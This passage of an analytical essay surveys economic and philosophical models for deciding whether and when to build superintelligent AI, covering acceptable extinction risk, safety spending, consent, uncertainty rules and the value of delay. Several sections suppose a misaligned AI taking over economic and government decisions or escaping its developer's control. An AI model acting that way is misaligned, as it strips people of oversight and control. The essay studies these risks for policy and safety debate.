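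The amount of risk worth accepting depends heavily on γ. With γ at 1, Jones finds that society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would reach one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. With γ at 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of 2 per cent.

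A second version is closer to Bostrom's choice between now and never. Society either adopts AI and takes the whole risk at once, or does without it and keeps growing at 2 per cent a year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10 per cent, and if it makes consumption infinite immediately. He works out each case with the death rate unchanged and with it halved, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

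| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent. It would move people from 6 to 7 on the welfare scale, which would be worth a one-in-seven chance of death if they otherwise stayed at 6. But ordinary growth would bring them part of the way to 7 anyway, and with Jones's other figures this halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen.

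Longer life has no such ceiling in this model. Avoiding cancer gives a person more years alive, which is also what extinction would take away, so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter even with γ at 3. Whether AI extends life matters more to the decision than whether the risk is 5 or 10 per cent. With γ above 1, as economists usually prefer, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should reject AI that brings only wealth but accept AI that also doubles lifespans.

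### A planner who may never build

Two other economists, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reach much more cautious conclusions. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who chooses on humanity's behalf. They break the path to catastrophe into four steps, each with its own probability. AI that can do every job better than people arrives (*p*₁). It takes over the main decisions in the economy and government (*p*₂). Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), or they are good at first but the AI cannot correct them when circumstances change (*p*₄). The total probability of catastrophe is:

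*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If each step has an even chance, the total is about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner argue that the fastest growth requires the takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The planner in their model therefore cannot have explosive growth while people stay in charge. If human supervision would slow growth only a little, keeping people in charge is a safer option that the model leaves out.

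They then ask how high a chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept in return for such AI. If the AI raises yearly growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent, and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, then with γ at 0.7 the planner builds it at any risk short of certainty. With γ at 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 per cent. With γ at 1.5, the limit is 0.28 per cent. (The text gives 0.0028 per cent, but the table gives 0.0028 as a proportion.) With γ at 2, the limit is about one in 87,000.

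In some cases the planner never builds AI. With γ at 2, a three in 100,000 chance of immediate extinction is enough to rule out building it, even if it would make the economy grow by 40 per cent a year. The planner also refuses when γ is 0.7, the discount rate is only 0.2 per cent and AI is certain to cause extinction at some later date. Welfare without AI would then keep growing fast enough for the future to have infinite value, and no finite period of abundance could make up for losing it.

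Growiec and Prettner's planner can also be reckless. With γ at 1, growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner would accept certain extinction 42 years after the takeover. Few parents of young children would agree to that, which is a reason to distrust results based on this combination of values, including the 45 per cent limit.

The extreme caution at higher values of γ comes partly from Growiec and Prettner's choice to set the value of life to zero at bare subsistence. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. With γ at 2, life today would already have 99.998 per cent of the maximum possible value, so even a wonderful future could add almost nothing. The same figures would make a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones's estimate is six years, based on the value Americans put on avoiding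 a risk of death, so his limits of 2 to 7 per cent are a better guide to how much risk wealth alone could justify if γ is 2 or 3.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and considers how much to spend on safety, which is a separate question from whether to build it. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

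How much of that to spend depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main example, AI brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk were 0.5 per cent, the best spending would be 8.3 per cent of GDP.

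Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of runs but zero in 33 per cent, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These figures exclude people not yet born, and including as many future people as are alive now raised the best level in the main example from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

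In Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), a profile of his research, Jones recommends spending at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on AI safety. The case for spending much more than the world does now is stronger than the case for any exact amount, because it assumes only a modest risk, an ordinary value of life and some effective way to use the money. The last assumption is the least certain, since nobody has tried to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI safety, and there may not be enough trained researchers or good ideas to use that much money.

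Growiec and Prettner also conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety. Their agreement with Jones matters because their models differ so much on whether to build at all. The argument can also support slowing AI progress. In the Covid-19 comparison, the "spending" was lost economic activity, and slower AI progress would also mean giving up some economic activity. If a delay reduced the risk as effectively as research did, it would be worth some lost growth.

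### What life expectancy leaves out

Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of people the launch is expected to kill. His first model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people. If the survivors lived for 1,400 years, the average in both cases would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the 40 years expected without a launch. Yet almost anyone would condemn a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity for the benefit of the rest, and if the two choices really were equal, the gamble would deserve the same condemnation.

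A defender can reply that the two choices are morally different. Killing people according to a plan violates their rights, while developing a risky technology exposes everyone to the same danger. The planned killing also produces extreme inequality, even if a fair lottery picks the survivors. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on rights and fairness, which the model leaves out, and a defender who appeals to them has to let critics of the gamble do so too.

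The gamble is worse in one respect because it could leave nobody alive to have children and rebuild, whereas if 3 per cent of people survived, there would be about 240 million people who could. Jones acknowledges that his own model also leaves out this difference, giving a 10 per cent chance of extinction the same weight as the death of 10 per cent of the population. He accepts that many people see the two differently and that their view could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

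People can care about extinction in this way without taking the impersonal view. People alive today care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. Parents want their children to outlive them, and many people want humanity to continue after their death. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but expects its effects roughly to cancel out, because grandparents might prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake while young adults might prefer to hurry for their parents'. He may be right about timing, but the wish for humanity to survive counts only against taking the risk, and a model of life-years leaves it out.

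The first model also leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Lasting AI tyranny could be worse than death, which would lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the chance of misalignment could be higher than the chance of extinction. For the same reason, a survey figure that covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment does not directly estimate *x*.

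### Consent

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but launching a superintelligence would also affect people who never agreed to it.

The usual reply is that nobody has consented to waiting either. A person dying of cancer did not agree to forgo a possible cure so that others could be safer. Bostrom argues that old, ill or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the case for moving quickly is stronger. Jones similarly finds that poorer people have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

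The conflict of interest between old and young is large. With the same 3 per cent discount rate and a 1,400-year life expectancy after launch, someone with 10 years left benefits from launching at any risk below 76 per cent. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 34 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, the older person would therefore want to launch and the younger person would not, even if they agreed on every fact.

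No option has everyone's agreement, but that doesn't entitle whoever can build the technology first to make the decision. Exposing healthy people to a new danger usually needs a stronger justification than failing to rescue people from an existing one. When a society must impose risks on some of its members, it normally decides through institutions that those members can influence, such as elected governments and courts.

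Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to build powerful AI before its safety is understood. They think these leaders' public behaviour suggests exceptionally little fear of existential risk. The leaders might therefore accept risks that most of humanity would reject.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's first model assumes that life expectancy stays the same forever if nobody builds superintelligence. Ordinary medical research, perhaps with help from more limited AI, might raise it, which would leave much less reason to accept the risk of building superintelligence. If research raised people's remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 86 per cent without discounting and 12 per cent at a 3 per cent discount rate.

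Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. Most people could then expect to live long enough to benefit from a much safer launch. But he thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

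Clinical trials would also delay cures that a superintelligence discovered. The first model overstates the case for launching because it assumes that the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. With better treatments for ageing, fewer people would die during any delay in AI development. Someone who wants to save the people alive today therefore has good reason to support medical research, whatever they think about the speed of AI development.

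### Future generations

On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction also includes every later generation. Bostrom applied this view in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and reached the opposite conclusion about delay. As he now summarises it, even very long delays to technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

Suppose a good future would last a billion years. Delaying it by ten years would lose one part in 100 million of its length, while lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, one part in 100, a million times more. The people who died during the delay would still matter, but they would be a tiny fraction of everyone whose life was at stake.

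The two papers are compatible because they start from different moral views. Bostrom says the 2026 paper examines only the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. Readers who give some weight to both views cannot simply average the two answers, because even a small concern for future generations can dominate the calculation if those generations might include trillions of people. They can avoid that conclusion only by limiting the weight they give to very large numbers, or by holding that creating a happy life is less important than saving an existing one.

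The impersonal view favours delay only under certain conditions. If other threats, such as war or an engineered disease, carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk, which would cancel the gain in the example above. Giving up superintelligence forever could also be a grave loss on this view, because it might leave humanity exposed to those threats and far short of its potential.

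Jones shows that concern for later generations can favour a gamble. If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the risk worth taking, and with γ at 2 the limit falls from 7 to 3 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer. This assumes that the death rate never improves without AI. If slower research could eventually deliver the same treatments, most future people would have long lives either way, and the gamble would extend only the lives of the generations who would otherwise have missed those treatments.

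## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A break-even risk of 7 or 30 per cent is useful only to someone who has a probability to compare with it, and many people doubt that anyone does. Some of them treat that doubt as a reason to go ahead and others as a reason to hold back. The bloggers Tyler Cowen, an economist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, argued about this in March 2023.

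### Cowen and Alexander

Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology. Nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil-fuel eras had any real idea of the changes to come. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks long argument makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than how a changed society would hold together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", although he supports alignment research and has funded some of it.

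Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because we have no idea how it will go. Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considered three possibilities.

Cowen might mean that new inventions almost never threaten humanity's survival, so we need strong evidence before we worry about AI. Alexander answers that the estimated risk depends on what we compare AI with. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his rough count, a more intelligent human species has appeared about a dozen times and has wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

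Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be traders, missionaries, scientists or long dead, and anyone could keep adding harmless possibilities until an attack looked very unlikely, without learning anything about the aliens.

The remaining option is to ignore a danger until somebody proves it exists. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors found no study of whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did.

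Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety, but his own rule for ignorance has a similar fault. He writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Only one of these three statements can be true: AI will kill everyone, AI will leave people alive but powerless, and AI will leave people flourishing. But the rule gives them a combined probability of 150 per cent. Alexander's estimate of extinction, 33 per cent, doesn't depend on this rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question at length.

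His quotations from Cowen leave out an important passage, in which Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen answers that staying on the ground is not an option. Americans have long enjoyed physical safety and little radical technological change, and he expects this stability to end soon whatever happens with AI. He argues that building AI may help against other threats to humanity and extend American leadership, while refusing to build it may leave Americans with the upheaval and nothing in return.

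This is a better argument, because it compares two uncertain futures instead of treating uncertainty as safety. But it relies on predictions that a radical agnostic seemingly could not make. Cowen expects that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad" and that international cooperation is not available. His use of history has another weakness, because only people who survive a technology can look back and be glad of it. The historical record could not include an invention that killed everyone.

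A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out that technical predictions can be easier than historical ones. An engineer can know that a certain reactor design could melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. The claim that developers would lose control of a model trained in a certain way is more like the prediction about the reactor, and experiments can provide evidence about it.

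Even if Cowen is right that refusing to build AI isn't safe either, his argument is little help in deciding how fast to build it. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner rejected both shutting everything down and simply going ahead. He wanted a crash programme of alignment research modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines quickly.

### When low confidence changes the decision

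An example with invented numbers shows when low confidence matters. Suppose that building an advanced AI pays 15 if it is safe and −85 if it causes catastrophe, and that not building pays 0. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, then:

expected value of building = 15 × (1 − *p*) − 85 × *p* = 15 − 100*p*

Building is worthwhile if *p* is below 15 per cent.

Ann is sure that *p* is 10 per cent. Ben thinks it is equally likely to be 1 or 19 per cent, so his credence in catastrophe is also 10 per cent, but he has low confidence in it. If they must make a final choice now, both should build, because building has an expected value of 5 for each of them. Ben's figure is the average of 14, if the lower probability is right, and −4, if the higher one is.

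Now suppose waiting would reveal the true figure. Ben would build at 1 per cent and refuse at 19, so he would get 14 or 0 with equal probability. His expected value would rise to 7, and he should accept any delay that reduces that value by less than 2. Ann gains nothing by waiting, because she expects to learn only what she already believes.

The information also has to be able to change the decision. If Ben thought *p* was either 6 or 14 per cent, he would build either way, so finding out which was right would be worth nothing to him.

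An unreliable test may be worth very little. Suppose Ben still thinks *p* is 1 or 19 per cent, and waiting gives him a test that picks the right figure four times out of five. After a bad result, the expected value of building would be −0.4, so he would not build. But the test would raise his overall expected value by only 0.2, a tenth of the gain from a perfect test. If the test were right seven times out of ten, building would still be worth 1.4 after a bad result. He would build whatever the test showed, so he should not wait for it.

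Low confidence can also be a reason not to give up AI forever. Cara thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1 or 39 per cent, so her credence is 20 per cent. If she had to choose between building now and never building, she would choose never. But if she could learn the true figure first, she would have an even chance of finding that building was worth 14, so her expected value would be 7.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when the possible levels of risk differ by orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 per cent, but he prefers to emphasise that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. That emphasis can mislead too. Suppose someone thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the risk is 1 per cent and a one-in-three chance that it is 28 per cent. The risk is then probably low, but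 the mean is 10 per cent, and the expected value of building now is 5, the same as for Ann and Ben. The spread matters if waiting is possible, because learning the true risk would be worth 4.3 to this person, more than twice what it is worth to Ben.

### What waiting has to teach

The 2 points that Ben gains are an example of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. They found that someone who compares only the average costs and benefits will choose development too readily. People who leave the wilderness alone now can still develop it next year, but they cannot restore it after developing it.

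This argument for waiting works only if the harm is irreversible and people would learn something by waiting. If a company could build an AI system, discover that it was dangerous and easily undo the damage, building might be the quickest way to learn.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. In its model, someone who expands the use of a technology learns from the results but cannot later reverse the expansion. Someone who waits gives up benefits in the meantime but may see side effects that take time to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo use the model to argue for speed limits that change as regulators learn more.

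They think the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems did not cause significant harm and continued scaling taught people a great deal. The growth in knowledge is the better reason, since a safe launch, like a century without catastrophe, is weak evidence of low risk. One safe launch would shift Ben's odds towards the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.2.

Waiting without doing research might reveal even less. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried and sceptical forecasters, who found no question likely to settle much of their disagreement by 2030. The case for delay therefore depends on what researchers could learn in the extra time. If results from today's models didn't apply to more capable ones, Ben could wait a year and still not know which figure was right. Learning by doing has a similar weakness because a developer who tests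 a new model learns more about that model than about its successor.

A company may also see less value in waiting than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for a developer that would gain disproportionately from success or that ignores some of the harm to others. Suppose a company shares Ben's beliefs but counts a catastrophe as −30 instead of −85. Its break-even risk is one in three, so it would build whether *p* was 1 or 19 per cent. It would see no point in waiting to find out which, even though finding out is worth 2 to society.

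### Rules that do without a single probability

Ben doesn't know which figure is right, but he is willing to call them equally likely. Many people would say he doesn't know enough to do even that. Decision theorists and lawyers have proposed rules for people who take this view.

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for such decisions. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

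The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle can forbid both acting and not acting. Building advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, so the principle forbids it. But a ban might let people die of diseases AI could have cured, or leave humanity to face a future pandemic without AI's help, so the principle forbids the ban too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

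One reply is to apply the principle only to the worst harms, and Sunstein himself accepts a version for catastrophes. Deaths from disease during a delay would be terrible, but humanity would survive them, so this version would give priority to preventing extinction. It is less helpful if refusing AI also leaves humanity exposed to extinction. Defenders can then add that a precaution is unacceptable if it creates a danger as grave as the one it prevents. This would favour a limited pause over a permanent ban, since ten years without superintelligence exposes humanity to other threats for much less time than giving it up forever. But comparing those dangers requires some idea of how likely they are, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

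Under maximin, a more exact rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Ann and Ben's example, the worst outcome of building is −85 and the worst outcome of not building is 0, so maximin forbids building. It would forbid building even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. But if refusing AI could end in an equally bad catastrophe, perhaps through a war or an epidemic that AI would have prevented, maximin would not favour either option.

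Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable only when people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle.

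AI arguably meets the requirements about unreliable probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The requirement about gains is more difficult because it depends on what AI would bring. In Charles Jones's model with γ at 2, even unlimited wealth would raise welfare only from 6 to 7, so a comfortable society might well forgo it. A much longer life is harder to dismiss as a small gain, especially for someone who is dying.

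Another approach is to use a range of credences instead of a single one. Someone might say only that *p* lies between 1 and 25 per cent, which matches the middle half of answers in AI Impacts' latest survey. The expected value of building then lies between 14 and −10. If the whole range were below 15 per cent, the choice would be easy. Because the range includes 15 per cent, this person needs a further rule to decide, and reasonable rules give different answers.

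| Rule | Building | Not building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value at the midpoint, 13% | 2 | 0 | Build |
| Best worst outcome (maximin) | −85 | 0 | Don't build |
| Best worst-case expected value within the range | −10 | 0 | Don't build |
| Smallest possible regret within the range | 10 | 14 | Build |

Regret here means how much worse an option turns out than the best available option. Building has a regret of 10 if *p* is 25 per cent, and refusing to build has a regret of 14 if *p* is 1 per cent. Building therefore has the smaller maximum regret, but refusing would have the smaller one if the top of the range were 30 per cent instead of 25.

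The rule in the third row makes low confidence matter even when nobody can learn anything by waiting. If the range were 1 to 19 per cent, the worst expected value of building would be −4, so the rule would forbid building, while Ann and Ben would both go ahead. Many people avoid gambles when they don't know the odds, and it seems reasonable to be especially careful when a mistake would be permanent. But the rule gives great influence to whoever sets the upper limit. A frightening enough scenario could extend the range past 15 per cent and so rule out building, even if hardly anyone believed it.

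A compromise is to give some weight to each end of the range. In this example, the person should build if they put less than 58 per cent of the weight on the 25 per cent end. The choice of weight reflects their attitude to risk, and no experiment could show which weight is correct. People who agree about the evidence for AI risk can therefore still disagree about the decision without either side being irrational.

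All these rules assume that people can list the options and their consequences. Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that governments deciding whether to use AI in public services often can't do this, and may not know where the problem begins and ends. Decisions about much more powerful AI are unlikely to be easier. That is a reason to distrust any rule that produces an exact answer, and to prefer options that people could revise when they discover they left something out.

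### Whether governments should use the estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to develop as a normal technology, think governments should not use estimates of existential risk at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways a forecaster might justify a probability. An insurer can use the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar enough to human extinction through AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts, but no comparable theory predicts whether people will lose control of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork.

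One argument is that a good record on other questions wouldn't show that a forecaster can be trusted on tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If judges score them by the squared difference between forecast and result, it would take roughly a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate a tiny risk ten-thousandfold, and nobody could tell from their record.

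How much this matters depends on the break-even risk. Ann and Ben would build whether *p* was 1 per cent or one in a million, so they needn't worry about this kind of error. But Growiec and Prettner's planner, whose break-even risk is about one in 87,000, would build at one in a million and not at 1 per cent. To use the most cautious models, we need accurate estimates of tiny risks, and we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether such estimates are accurate.

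Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't rely on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. This argument applies only to public policy, and they accept that forecasts of catastrophe may help companies and other private decision-makers. A frontier developer therefore can't use their essay to justify ignoring the probability of catastrophe when it decides whether to train its next model.

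*AI as Normal Technology* recommends policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. These include early-warning systems, a duty to report serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research that would reduce uncertainty about the risks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because society would then be poorly prepared if someone stole a model or its safeguards failed.

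They admit that one of their recommendations doesn't meet this standard. Encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download would increase competition and help defenders, but it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government that stopped encouraging such releases couldn't recall models people had already downloaded. The value of keeping options open is therefore a reason for more caution about this policy than about their others.

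### The replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until later measurements settled the question. The paper contrasts this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes more from an unpredictable future than from a lack of measurements.

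The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this distinction. Nobody has an objective probability of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. New information, such as a government's secret plans, could change those estimates just as a discovery about AI could change estimates of misalignment. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast but regards this as a difference of degree.

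If the distinction holds, it strengthens the case for waiting. When research can show whether a risk is real, Ben gains most by learning before he makes an irreversible choice. Astronomers could keep measuring YR4 because its course didn't depend on how quickly they worked, but AI developers can bring the danger closer while researchers are still trying to measure it.

The AI Futures Project, whose team includes Alexander, also compares the dismissal of speculative risks with early responses to Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 Cowen described a dispute between people who extrapolated the virus's rapid growth and people who thought extreme outcomes were rare. He wasn't sure who was right, but he was becoming more worried. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess then, without waiting for certainty. It acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's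 Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't advise governments to act as if AI were safe. Their recommendations would have made sense in early 2020 too, since hospitals and warning systems are useful in many kinds of emergency. But a country that had prepared only to cope with a pandemic would still have had to decide whether to close its borders.

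A more serious problem is that their uncertainty also applies to their own policies. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but this is a claim about which policy makes catastrophe more probable, and it needs the kind of evidence they say nobody has. A reader raised this objection in the comments on their essay, agreeing that policies should help even if the risk is negligible but asking whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

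A strategy that relies mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, is weakest against extinction or an irreversible loss of control, because nobody can recover from either. Resilience can limit the damage from a cyberattack or stop an epidemic early. But if the risk of those irreversible outcomes is substantial, governments also need ways to prevent them, and some of those would restrict what developers may do.

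A government that declines to name a probability still makes an assumption about it. If it accepts the payoffs in Ann and Ben's example and allows companies to build, it is acting as though *p* were below 15 per cent. Writing the number down lets other people see the assumption and argue with it, though it doesn't make the number accurate.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Because the evidence is so weak, much depends on who has the burden of proof, and Cowen thinks it falls on the people who are worried about AI. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) reports that in April 2023 he responded "Model this!" to a paper claiming that natural selection favours AI over humans. The next month, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom and empower the state.

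Economists have since built models, including one by Growiec and Prettner that sets out four steps to catastrophe. These models make the reasoning easier to check, but someone still has to guess the probability of each step. It is therefore reasonable to ask for models, but a model alone should not persuade anyone who doubts the numbers in it.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor likewise place the burden of justification on supporters of restrictions. They are replying to Thompson, a journalist who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it addresses harms that haven't yet happened, if it falls on people who are not directly responsible for them, or if a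 government imposes it by emergency powers or executive order.

In a passage that Koh and Sanguanmoo quote, the 2023 open letter asked developers not to build a powerful system until they had good grounds to expect that it would be beneficial and that its dangers could be controlled. Both sides can appeal to freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect people's freedom to build and use technology, while supporters of the letter can say that nobody should have to live with a danger that someone else created without permission.

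The test of direct responsibility helps separate some cases. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the developer can say that the criminal caused the harm. If a company trains a model that escapes its control, there may be no criminal to blame. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, restrictions aimed at loss of control need less justification than those aimed at misuse, at least in this respect.

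The standard of proof should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. With a loss of 85, Ann and Ben need to be more than 85 per cent sure that building is safe. If the loss were 985, they would need to be more than 98.5 per cent sure. Similarly, a government needs stronger evidence to ban AI permanently than to delay one training run by three months, because it can end the delay if the worry proves unfounded.

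Developers are best placed to provide much of the evidence because they have the unreleased models, training records and internal test results. If outsiders had to prove that a model was dangerous before a company had to slow down, the burden of proof would fall on the people with the least access. But developers have no accepted method of proving that a more capable model is safe, so demanding complete proof from them would amount to a ban. A fair rule would state in advance what evidence is sufficient and let people other than the developer check it.

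## Models of delay: what extra time buys

Waiting can reveal how dangerous a technology is and give researchers time to make it safer. But slower development sometimes increases the danger. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from and how much safety research achieves in the extra months.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the distinction between state hazard and step hazard from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to work out when slowing down helps. State hazard adds up for as long as an AI model runs, because the model could cause a catastrophe on any day. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long the advance takes.

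Gan measures both dangers as hazard rates. A rate of 0.01 a month means roughly a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month, provided none has happened yet. Over a year, the rates add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or 11 per cent, which is slightly below 12 per cent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a company takes a year to reach its most capable model. State hazard is 0.01 a month, or 0.12 over the year, and the steps together add 0.2. The cumulative hazard is 0.32, which gives a 27 per cent probability of catastrophe. If the company takes two years over the same steps and learns nothing about safety, state hazard doubles to 0.24, step hazard stays at 0.2, and the probability rises to 36 per cent.

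Suppose the company spends the extra year on safety research before it takes any steps, and that this research halves every later hazard. The pause adds 0.12, but the later hazard falls from 0.32 to 0.16, so the total is 0.28 and the probability is 24 per cent. The year is worthwhile only if the research removes more than 37.5 per cent of the later hazard. If the company paused with a model that was almost harmless, a much smaller improvement would be enough.

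### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model adds a third option to his choice between now and never, which is to launch superintelligence later. It again counts only people who already exist and keeps the same yearly risks of death, *m*₀ (1/40) before a launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. Safety work lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed proportion *g* each year, which is equivalent to a continuous rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Rearranging his formula shows that people should keep waiting until the launch risk falls to a cut-off, *c*:

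*c* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk starts at *p*₀, the best delay is (1 ÷ *r*) × ln(*p*₀ ÷ *c*) years, or zero if *p*₀ is already below *c*. The formulas give these results:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch once the risk falls to | 69% | 32% | 19% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Best delay in years, starting from 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
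| Best delay in years, starting from 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Best delay in years, starting from 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

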